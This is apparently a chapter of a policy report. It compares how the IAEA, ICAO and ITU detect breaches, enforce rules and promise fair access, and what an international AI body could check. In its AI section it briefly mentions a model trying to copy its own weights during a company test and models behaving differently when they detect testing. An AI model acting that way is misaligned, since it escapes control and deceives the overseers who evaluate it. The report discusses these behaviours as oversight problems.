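A rule that members must test a model before releasing its weights achieves little unless someone detects breaches and can stop them. An organisation can be good at finding breaches but bad at correcting them. In the earlier example of a bargain over access, a country complied only if the organisation had a more than 83 percent chance of finding a breach and acting on it. An organisation that found 90 percent of breaches and acted on 90 percent of those would act on only 81 percent of all breaches, so the country would not comply.

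The IAEA and ICAO have spent decades looking for breaches. The IAEA checks the nuclear material itself, while ICAO checks whether governments supervise their airlines properly.

### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps national accounts of it. It also submits the design of every nuclear plant, including the layout and the route material takes through the building. It must give the agency preliminary information on a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, according to the IAEA safeguards glossary.

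The agency then checks the accounts. If a store held 100 kilograms of plutonium in January, received 20 and shipped 30, it should hold 90 in December. If inspectors measure 89, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors compare the records with the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras to watch the material between visits. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 checks on the ground and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

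Inspectors can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so the agency plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). Inspectors visit more often where a country could quickly turn its material into weapon parts. The agency estimates that this would take about a week for plutonium metal and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium.

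A bomb can be made with less material than the IAEA's thresholds. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The IAEA's figure therefore depends partly on what its members are willing to pay for.

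Each year the staff draw a conclusion about every country with safeguards. For 2025 they concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries had stayed in peaceful use, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. Another 63 countries had given inspectors the same wide access as those 75, but the staff had not finished evaluating them.

If IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA must, under its Statute, call on the country to correct it and report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance, and members can suspend a persistent offender's voting rights, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state.

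The IAEA's Board can report a country to the Security Council without proving that it is building a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the Board can do this if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Otherwise a government could avoid being reported by refusing to let inspectors in. But Carlson finds that members have never agreed on definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance", which leaves the Board wide scope to decide cases on political grounds.

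South Korea benefited from this in 2004, when it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a very small amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. That decision is defensible given the small amount and South Korea's cooperation, but the Board might have treated a country with fewer allies among its members more harshly.

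### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They discovered a huge secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings inspectors had never entered. That September, inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

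The agency failed to detect the breach because it had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had hardly checked whether it was complete. Enforcement then worked unusually well, and by early 1994 the agency had removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and overseen the destruction of its main nuclear weapons facilities. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and few organisations can expect that much force behind them.

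A decade later, the agency assessed Iraq correctly, but its assessment did not prevent an invasion. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme either.

In North Korea, by contrast, the agency found the breach almost at once. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium several times. The agency asked to visit two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

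The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks. The council asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. The United States got a partial correction in a 1994 deal, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years under inspection, until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze was a better result than the final outcome suggests, but securing it took an offer of energy as well as the agency's finding.

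### The Additional Protocol of 1997

In 1993, the IAEA responded to Iraq with a review called Programme 93+2. Its staff separated the improvements they could make under existing agreements from those that needed governments' consent. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that adopts it must tell the agency about activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit places where the country has declared no material, usually at a day's notice.

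South Korea made its disclosure after its Additional Protocol came into force and required a fuller declaration, so the wider reporting duty does seem to help reveal undeclared activity. By June 2025, 138 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. But adopting the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline the inspections most likely to find it. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol for a time without ratifying it, and North Korea never adopted one.

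### Who found the breaches

Carlson counts six countries that the Board had reported for non-compliance by 2022. The agency's routine inspections were rarely the first to expose a problem in these countries.

| Country | Year reported | What first exposed the breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Special inspections after a war | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government came forward | The country corrected its record |
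| North Korea | 1993 | The IAEA's own samples | A freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
| Libya | 2004 | Libya's disclosure after secret talks with Britain and the US | Libya gave up its equipment |
| Iran | 2006 | An exiled opposition group in 2002 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, then a new dispute |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel's bombing of a suspected reactor in 2007 | The Security Council did not act |

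In five of the six cases, someone other than a routine inspector supplied the first clue. Inspectors still helped afterwards. In Syria, for example, they found uranium particles at the bombed site, and the government could not convincingly explain them. The table leaves out countries that chose not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them, and nobody knows how many there are.

Romania and Libya corrected their breaches most easily, because their governments had already decided to. Iraq did so under extreme pressure. The governments of North Korea, Iran and Syria resisted for years. Detection has improved since 1991, but enforcement depends mostly on what the Security Council's permanent members want.

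### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors, and later imposed sanctions. Iran ignored most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), but in 2015 it accepted limits and closer inspection in a deal with six powers and the EU. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran then began enriching more uranium, and to a higher level.

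On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance (The Express Tribune, 2026). Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at sites it had not declared. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors meant to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025).

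Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. Another war began in February 2026. That June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand access and a full account of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, Associated Press, 2026). On 9 September it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

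Inspectors had made no further progress by late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only Iranian site they had visited in the previous quarter was the Bushehr power plant. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a confidential document in which the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

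The missing uranium is the most serious problem. Before the attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At that level, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not told the agency what happened to this stock. The agency therefore "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran denies wanting a bomb, and the agency's statement does not mean that Iran has one.

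Iran's foreign ministry blames the attacks, arguing that there was no breach until the United States and Israel bombed the sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sees no technical obstacle. The attacks are a reasonable explanation for why inspectors can't enter a collapsed tunnel, but they don't explain why Iran has given no written account of where the uranium is. Nor do they explain the Board's first finding, on the undeclared sites, which came before the bombing.

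The Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any penalty and have condemned the referral, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes. A referral is also less of a threat to a country already under sanctions and air strikes. The six earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into force in 2025, according to Kitsell (2025), Britain's ambassador to the agency, although Russia and China reject that step as invalid.

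Before June 2025 the agency detected most of what mattered. It measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram, reported the rising enrichment and pursued the unexplained traces. Enforcement had already failed by the time the bombing and Iran's refusal destroyed the agency's ability to detect. Slow detection makes promises harder to keep, as in the repeated game, and this gap in detection has lasted a year and a half. Other governments may have learned that inspected sites can become targets, which would give them a reason to declare less.

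### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO at first relied on governments to report their own departures from its standards, as Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires. If ICAO changes a standard, a country that won't follow the new version has 60 days to give notice. ICAO passes this information on to other members, so an airline can learn, for example, that a country marks its runways differently.

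Governments may legally notify ICAO that they do not meet a standard, and doing so is often sensible. But these notices are a poor way to find incompetence, because an aviation authority with three inspectors may not know which standards it fails to meet. During the 1990s, crashes and foreign inspections showed that many governments were licensing airlines they could not supervise. ICAO began voluntary assessments in 1996 and has regularly audited the safety oversight of all its members since 1999.

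The auditors examine the government and not its airlines. They look at eight elements of supervision:

- the main aviation law
- the detailed regulations under it
- an authority with the power and money to act
- enough qualified technical staff
- guidance and tools for those staff
- licensing and certification of pilots, airlines and others
- continuing surveillance of licence holders
- action to fix the problems that surveillance finds

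The auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether inspectors have checked an airline's maintenance before certifying it. The score, called effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A country that satisfies the auditors on 420 of 600 questions scores 70 percent, which is close to the world average in recent years. Countries tend to do well on legislation, which they can quickly copy from a good existing law, and badly on qualified staff and surveillance, because building a team of inspectors takes years and decent salaries.

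ICAO publishes the scores, but a low one carries no penalty. ICAO has a stronger tool for urgent dangers, the notice of a significant safety concern. Auditors raise one when a government lets an airline or another licence holder operate below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. The government gets a short time to respond. If its response doesn't remove the danger, ICAO alerts all members and posts the notice on its website.

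### Markets that give the findings force

ICAO cannot ground airlines, but governments with attractive markets can. The US regulator, the FAA, has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992, using ICAO's standards and now the same eight elements. If a country fails, the FAA puts it in Category 2. The country's airlines may keep their existing US flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones or carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers.

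The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or all airlines from a particular country, and its experts consider ICAO's audits alongside checks on aircraft that land in Europe. The list can include airlines that have never flown to Europe, and travel agents and insurers notice who is on it. Neither the FAA nor the EU has to follow ICAO's findings, but the audits give them common standards and a reason to investigate, and Article 33 of the Chicago Convention gives them a legal basis for acting.

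In January 2015, ICAO's auditors visited Thailand and found that the government had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights before ICAO published its notice in June. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 that December. The EU decided not to ban Thai airlines but kept monitoring them. Tourism made up a large part of the Thai economy, so the government could hardly ignore these actions.

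Within months the government replaced its aviation department with a new authority and began recertifying its international airlines with help from foreign experts. In September 2017 it stopped several airlines from flying abroad because they hadn't yet been recertified. ICAO removed its notice that October. The FAA didn't restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025, more than ten years after ICAO's audit.

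Thailand's correction is strong evidence that its conduct changed, because the government disrupted its own airlines to pass. ICAO's finding probably started the process. It is harder to know how much of the work Thailand would have done without losing flights, but the order of events suggests that market pressure mattered a great deal.

Russia had much less to lose when ICAO raised a concern about it in 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, foreign lessors wanted hundreds of aircraft back, and Russia entered many of them in its own register while they were still registered abroad. This double registration made it unclear which authority was responsible for an aircraft's safety. ICAO notified its members, but Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so they could no longer use the threat of shutting them out.

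The strongest countries are also harder to discipline, though not impossible. No government seriously considered banning all American airlines after the two 737 MAX crashes. But China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and within two days so many other regulators had followed that the United States was nearly alone in letting it fly. The United States then grounded it too. National regulators made these decisions, not ICAO, using their authority over their own airspace. They were also acting against one aircraft type, which was much easier than acting against a whole country.

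This arrangement is unfair in some ways. The United States and the European Union decide which countries pass, and a poor country may wait years to be reassessed after fixing its faults. Countries whose airlines have no prospect of flying to either market are also under less pressure to improve, although their passengers need safe aircraft just as much.

### Do higher audit scores mean fewer crashes?

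ICAO has compared its audit scores with accident records and reported that countries with lower scores tend to have higher accident rates. This correlation does not show that audits prevent crashes. Poor countries often have low scores, and they also have older aircraft, worse weather forecasts and shorter runways. Any of these could cause accidents even in a country with excellent government inspectors.

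Accidents are also too rare to show an audit's effect on a single country. A country with 200,000 flights a year and two accidents per million flights would expect four accidents in a decade. If better supervision cut the rate by a quarter, it would expect three, a difference that could easily be luck. Researchers would have to pool many countries and compare each one's record before and after its supervision improved, while allowing for new aircraft and airports. Until someone does this convincingly, the main evidence for audits is changes such as Thailand's, where the government hired inspectors and stopped unsafe airlines from flying.

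### What 224 studies of treaties found

The IAEA and ICAO might be unusual, so it helps to compare them with treaties in general. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the widest review in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries and pooled results from the 82 best. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and the sea, security, and trade and finance.

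Only the treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled results for the other five areas showed no measurable benefit, and some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the praise and faced no consequences for ignoring it.

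Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice in the review that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups of countries also tended to do better than those from large forums, possibly because each extra participant wants some provision weakened.

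The review's findings fit the aviation record well, since losing a market is a financial penalty even if ICAO doesn't impose it. They are discouraging for AI, where nearly every existing arrangement relies on transparency. WAICO, with 38 signatories and no known penalties, has few of the features the review links to success.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a general rule. Governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to obey, an objection Downs and colleagues raised against simple counts of compliance. If so, the penalties would look more useful than they are. Trade is also easier to measure than security, because economists have decades of customs records, while a nuclear war that didn't happen leaves no data. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some areas may lack good studies. The review also excluded agreements between two countries, including many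 of the US–Soviet arms treaties.

The finding on oversight seems to mean that oversight does little by itself. Inspectors are still useful, because an organisation cannot punish a breach that nobody has found. In the case of North Korea's plutonium, for example, the inspectors did their work, but the Security Council did not follow it up.

### What AI bodies could check now

Four kinds of checks on AI developers are possible with current methods, and the table shows who does something similar today. The European Union is the only body made up of several countries that can require any of these checks, and only for models on its own market.

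| What to check | Who does something like it now | Who can require it across borders | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents | OECD, mostly from news stories; EU's AI Office | EU | Fines in the EU |
| Published test results | National AI safety institutes; independent researchers | EU | Fines or removal from the EU market |
| A developer's safety practices | Private auditors; OECD questionnaires | EU, in part | Fines in the EU |
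| Declared computing use | EU's AI Office | EU | Fines in the EU |

#### Incident reports

ICAO's rules have long required the country where an aircraft crashes to open an inquiry, and they let the countries that registered and built the aircraft take part. No worldwide body has such a rule for AI. The OECD collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from news stories, and has drawn up a common form for describing them. Journalists will report on a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, but they will usually not hear about a model that tried to copy its own weights during a test inside a company.

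Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. WAICO's Council could ask its members to send reports from hospitals and ministries, but as far as is known, its agreement doesn't oblige them to do so. A voluntary system could still help, particularly if it protected those who reported. If hospitals in five countries reported that the same X-ray software missed tumours in patients with an old lung infection, the pattern would be much clearer than it would be from one country's reports.

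#### Published test results

Developers often publish their own results on whether a model will help with a cyberattack or can get round its safeguards. Someone else needs to repeat the tests, as the IAEA repeats a country's measurements. The national AI safety institutes can do this if a developer gives them access, but developers may reasonably want to keep a new model secret.

An outside body can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. This is a large exception, because many of the models spreading through WAICO's member countries are Chinese and open. A university in Nairobi could download one and check its medical advice in Swahili, and WAICO could fund the work and publish the results without any new legal power. Its Council would have to approve the budget, and China might dislike the findings, so publishing a bad result would be an early test of the organisation's independence.

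An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a kilogram of plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A good test result therefore gives inspectors less assurance than finding all the plutonium in storage.

#### Audits of developers

An auditor can check things that testing the finished model won't reveal, such as whether a company followed its own safety policy, who can access the model's weights and whether managers overruled a warning. Private firms already do some of this when a developer hires them. Developers answer the OECD's questionnaire, but nobody visits to check whether the answers are true. The EU's AI Office comes closest to an inspection because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

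An international body could audit governments, as ICAO does. It could check whether a country has an AI law, whether its supervisor can stop a release and whether that supervisor has staff who can interpret a test report. Governments may accept this more readily than audits of companies, because no foreign inspector would enter a private laboratory. WAICO, the OECD or the UN could offer such audits to members who volunteer, much as ICAO did in 1996. But an audit of Kenya's supervisor would reveal little about a model trained in California, so the countries with frontier developers would have to volunteer too.

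#### Declared computing use

The most capable models require enormous amounts of computation, which inspectors can count. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the EU when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. An international body could require similar declarations from every large data centre and compare them with the number of chips at each site.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. In 30 days they could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the owner declared one training run of 0.5 × 10²⁵, inspectors would want to know what the chips did with the remaining capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁵. The chips may have served customers or stood idle, and records of electricity use and customers' bills would help to show which. Unlike missing plutonium, missing computation leaves nothing for inspectors to find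 later, so the data centre would have to keep trustworthy records at the time.

An owner could also leave out a whole data centre, as Iraq left out whole buildings. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity bills would help to reveal that. Governments hold or could demand much of this information, but no worldwide organisation has the authority to ask for it. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might let one government question the other about a suspicious site, though neither has promised to let the other enter one.

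#### Getting a fault corrected

In practice the EU has the strongest means of correction, because under the AI Act it can fine developers or make them withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people. Other countries could take notice of these decisions, as they do of the EU's list of banned airlines. But withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and a developer that uses a dangerous model only internally may have no European sales to lose.

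WAICO's members could create a smaller version of this pressure by agreeing that their ministries and hospitals would not buy a model whose developer had concealed a serious incident. Each government already controls its own purchases, so none would need new powers over foreign companies. A Chinese developer hoping to sell to Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa would then have a commercial reason to report its failures. The governments would have to keep to the agreement even when it meant giving up a cheap model, because suppliers would notice whether they did.

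## Have promises of fair access been kept?

A government that turns down a cheap AI model on safety grounds gives up some of the access to AI that most WAICO members hope to gain. Governments have promised poorer countries fair access to a technology before, most precisely in the case of satellites. In the 1980s the ITU's members reserved a place in orbit for almost every country, including many that had no prospect of launching a satellite.

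### First come, first served in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears still from the ground and a fixed antenna can stay pointed at it. This makes the geostationary orbit valuable for broadcasting and long-distance links. Room in this orbit is scarce because neighbouring satellites on the same frequency interfere with each other.

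Under the ITU's ordinary procedure, the country that files first has priority. A government sends the ITU the planned satellite's position, frequencies and coverage. The ITU publishes the details, and governments that expect interference negotiate with the government that filed. The ITU then enters the frequencies in an international register, and later applicants must avoid interfering with them. The holder has seven years to start using the frequencies. Galeriu (2018) points out in *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* that nothing obliges the holder to give the position back when the satellite wears out.

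This rule favours whoever can use a position soonest, so it wastes little of the orbit if everyone files honestly. But developing countries feared that by the time they could afford a satellite, richer countries would hold all the good positions. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia and several other countries on the equator claimed sovereignty over the stretches of orbit above their territory. Other governments overwhelmingly rejected the claim, but the complaint about unequal access was harder to dismiss.

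### A reserved place for every country

The ITU's members first reserved orbital positions for satellite television, in 1977 for most of the world and in 1983 for the Americas. At a conference that met in Geneva in 1985 and 1988, they did the same for satellites that carry traffic such as telephone calls and internet data between ground stations. The stated aim of the resulting treaty text, Appendix 30B of the ITU's Radio Regulations, is to "guarantee in practice" fair access for all countries.

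Each country got an orbital position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, to serve only its own territory. The reservation does not expire, so a country can leave it unused for decades. Before a satellite can use it, the ITU requires the government to convert it into a working assignment, which involves checking the satellite's actual design for interference.

Few governments have done so. The ITU's (2023) list of every reservation as of that May shows conversions by ten countries: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. The list covers about 175 countries, so after 35 years roughly 6 percent had a converted reservation. None was in Africa. Foggia and Mendas, engineers at the satellite operator Eutelsat, write in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting* that "many countries" have converted theirs,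 but they may be counting conversions that later lapsed.

A country with unused reservations may still have a satellite, since it can also file for frequencies outside the plan. Reservations can also be useful. Bolivia's first satellite, launched in 2013, occupies 87.2 degrees west, one of the two positions that the television plan for the Americas reserves for Bolivia. Bolivia had held the legal right to that position for thirty years before it had the means to use it. The satellite cost about $300 million, and a Chinese state bank lent most of the money.

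The 1988 plan also made satellites harder to fund. A satellite that may serve only Malawi has to recover its cost from customers there, whereas a commercial operator can spread the same cost over a continent. The plan assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres wide, depending on the frequency, but most customers now want much smaller dishes. In 2019 ITU's members created a special procedure to improve access to these frequencies. Nobody had applied to use it by March 2025, according to ITU's *REPORTS CALLED BY RESOLUTION 218 (BUCHAREST, 2022)* (2025).

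### How reservations lost their value

Some countries lost much of what had been reserved for them without knowingly giving it up. The members allowed extra satellite networks into the reserved frequencies if the affected countries agreed, but a government that did not answer a request in time counted as having agreed. A ministry with one radio engineer could easily miss a technical notice that a large operator's specialists had spent months preparing.

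The effect on signals was sometimes severe. The plan's standard is a signal about 126 times as strong as the interference (21 decibels above it). On the ITU's 2023 figures for the higher of the two frequency ranges, Burundi's signal would be no stronger than the interference at its worst-affected place, and Malawi's would be one-eighth as strong. The ITU attributes both cases to this kind of silent agreement. These figures are calculated from filings, not measured. Most countries' reservations were still in good condition.

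The extra networks went mainly to countries that already had satellite industries. In the higher range, governments had registered 126 networks by May 2023, including the converted reservations. France (including its filings for Eutelsat), Russia and Luxembourg accounted for 53 of them, while RASCOM, a joint African satellite organisation, had two. Seven countries, including Eritrea, Tajikistan and Timor-Leste, still had no reservation under the 1988 plan in March 2025. Most of the seven joined the ITU after 1988. The ITU warned in 2023 that it was becoming harder to find suitable positions for newcomers.

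The members eventually repaired some of the damage. Silent agreement had harmed the television reservations more widely, and in 2019 the members let 55 countries apply for new ones. Forty-five applied, and by the end of 2023 forty of them had replaced a damaged reservation and South Sudan had gained its first. A conference in 2023 also tightened the rules on silent agreement, and two countries have since restored the quality of their 1988 reservations. These changes are good evidence that the promise still has some effect, though the repair began nearly two decades after the members last redrew the television plan.

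### Tonga's filings and "paper satellites"

Tonga profited from the first-come rule without owning a satellite. In 1990 it filed for 16 geostationary positions, and it obtained six the following year. An American businessman had set up a private company, Tongasat, to manage them. Galeriu reports that Tongasat rented some to a firm in Colorado and auctioned the rest for $2 million a year. Colombia objected that Tonga was claiming a shared resource. Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, called the practice financial speculation.

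Tonga had followed the procedure, and its critics included organisations that already held many positions. Arguably, a small country should not have to leave a valuable right unused because it cannot afford a satellite. But Tonga had filed for far more positions than it could need instead of waiting for a fair share, and other poor countries lost the chance to claim them. Part of the income also went to a private company, so a fairer division between states did not guarantee that ordinary Tongans would benefit.

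Other governments also registered satellites that existed only in documents, which the industry calls "paper satellites". Speculative claims cost almost nothing because filing was free until 1999. The ITU was reluctant to contradict a government. When Iran said it had begun using a position at 26 degrees east, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board let the claim stand despite having reason to doubt that the satellite existed. France and Saudi Arabia wanted to operate nearby, and the dispute lasted until 2012.

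In 2009 the ITU asked governments to remove unused entries and began investigating them. Governments and the ITU removed 145 networks, 45 percent of those investigated. ITU's *Confirmation of a decision to cancel frequency assignments of satellite networks* (2010), written for the board's meeting late that year, lists four of Tongasat's networks. In 2012 the members finally defined bringing a frequency into use as keeping a satellite able to use it at the position for 90 days in a row.

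Rich countries now face the deadlines too. In July 2025 Norway asked for a deadline extension because a satellite of the American company Viasat was late. The board replied that the satellite had no launch window and asked Norway for evidence of its efforts to meet the deadline (Advanced Television, *Viasat suffers rejection by ITU*, 2025). Enforcing deadlines makes hoarding harder but favours countries that can build on time. The reservations therefore remain the only protection for countries that cannot.

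### Large constellations in low orbit

The reservations cover only the geostationary orbit, while much of the satellite industry has moved to lower orbits. Satellites a few hundred kilometres up pass overhead in minutes, so an operator needs hundreds or thousands of them for continuous service. SpaceX had launched more than 10,000 for its Starlink internet service by late 2025. No country has a reserved share of low orbit, where the first-come rule applies.

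Since 2019 an operator has had to launch a tenth of its constellation within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. This makes it harder to claim frequencies for constellations that nobody will build, but it gives latecomers no frequencies. SpaceX has also filed through Tonga. The ITU registered one such notice, for 29,988 satellites, in October 2023, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*.

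The European space policy institute ESPI (2024) notes that in 2022 the ITU's members ordered studies "as a matter of urgency" on fair access to both kinds of orbit. By May 2025 an ITU working group had begun writing a handbook of best practices for low orbit, but the handbook will not oblige anyone to leave room for others. The members could change the binding rules at their next radio conference, in 2027. About 80 percent of that conference's agenda concerns satellites and similar systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026).

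Yet the constellations have arguably done more for rural users than the reservations have. A farmer in Kenya or Nigeria who can afford a Starlink dish can buy one without waiting for a national satellite. That is progress if fair access means being able to use the technology, but if it means that a country controls part of the technology, Kenya and Nigeria are as dependent as the Bogotá Declaration's signatories feared.

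### The telephone gap and who closed it

The ITU's other major promise of access concerned ordinary telephones. In the early 1980s it set up an independent commission under a British diplomat, Donald Maitland. The commission's 1984 report, *The Missing Link*, found that nine industrial countries had three quarters of the world's 600 million telephones. It set the goal of bringing almost everyone within easy reach of a telephone by the early 21st century, though in many villages this would be a shared telephone.

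The world went well past that goal. Mobile networks covered about 90 percent of people by 2010, and 97 percent now live within range of at least a 3G network. The gap is now measured by internet use. The ITU (2026) estimates that about 6.3 billion people use the internet and two billion do not. The table gives the ITU's figures for 2026, as reported by Wang (2026) in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*.

| | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
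|---|---|---|---|
| Use the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| Own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | 84% | Over 95% | 57% |
| Live within range of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |

Private money built most of these networks. Mobile operators invest roughly $200 billion a year, about a thousand times the ITU's budget. Cheap handsets and prepaid cards then made phones affordable to people without a bank account or a steady income. In a 2001 study of 30 African and Latin American countries, the economist Scott Wallsten linked competition between phone companies to more lines and lower prices.

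Kenya and Ethiopia both belonged to the ITU and could ask it for help. Kenya let mobile companies compete from about 2000, while Ethiopia kept a state monopoly for another two decades. By 2010 Kenya had around 60 mobile subscriptions per 100 people and Ethiopia about eight. Kenya was also richer, which explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The ITU deserves more credit for its technical work than for its aid. By coordinating frequencies and 3G standards, it helped manufacturers sell the same phones in many countries, which brought prices down. But others did much of this work, since European governments and companies developed GSM, the dominant 2G standard, outside the ITU. ITU advisers also encouraged governments to set up independent telecoms regulators, which may explain some of the gains from competition.

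Markets have been less successful with the people who remain offline. At least a fifth of the world's population lives within range of a mobile network but does not use the internet. Some cannot afford a smartphone or a data plan, some cannot read, and some find little online in their own language. Operators have less reason to pay to solve these problems, so the ITU's help could make the most difference here.

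### Aviation and nuclear help

ICAO launched its "No Country Left Behind" campaign in December 2014 to help countries that struggled to meet its safety standards. It sends experts, trains inspectors and encourages richer members to assist poorer ones. The average audit score across all countries was a little over 60 percent when the campaign began and is now close to 70 percent.

The campaign does not account for the whole rise. Thailand recertified its airlines during these years, but largely because foreign regulators were restricting their flights. Other countries already had support from regional programmes and foreign donors. To isolate the campaign's effect, ICAO would have to compare countries it helped with similar ones it did not. Funding is also uncertain. ICAO's safety fund relies on voluntary contributions, and countries that use its larger technical cooperation programme mostly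 pay for their own projects, which fits poorly with a promise to leave no country behind.

The IAEA funds safeguards from compulsory contributions and access mostly from voluntary ones. Safeguards take more than a third of the regular budget, to which every member must contribute. That budget also pays the staff who manage technical cooperation. But a separate voluntary fund of close to €100 million a year pays for most of the equipment, fellowships and expert visits. The agency tells each member what its share would be, and the member decides whether to pay it.

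In most years members pay most of what the agency asks for, but the Board regularly approves projects it cannot yet fund. These projects wait on a list until a donor chooses one, so funding for a cancer clinic may depend on whether the project appeals to a particular government. Developing countries have argued for decades that the money should be "sufficient, assured and predictable". Members repeat those words in their annual resolutions but have not made contributions compulsory.

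This pattern contradicts the fear that an organisation promoting a technology will underfund its controls to pay for the aid it gives. The IAEA's richest members cared most about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and they made all members pay for that work. Protection against accidents fared less well, and the agency relies on voluntary contributions for much of that work too.

### What the AI promises amount to

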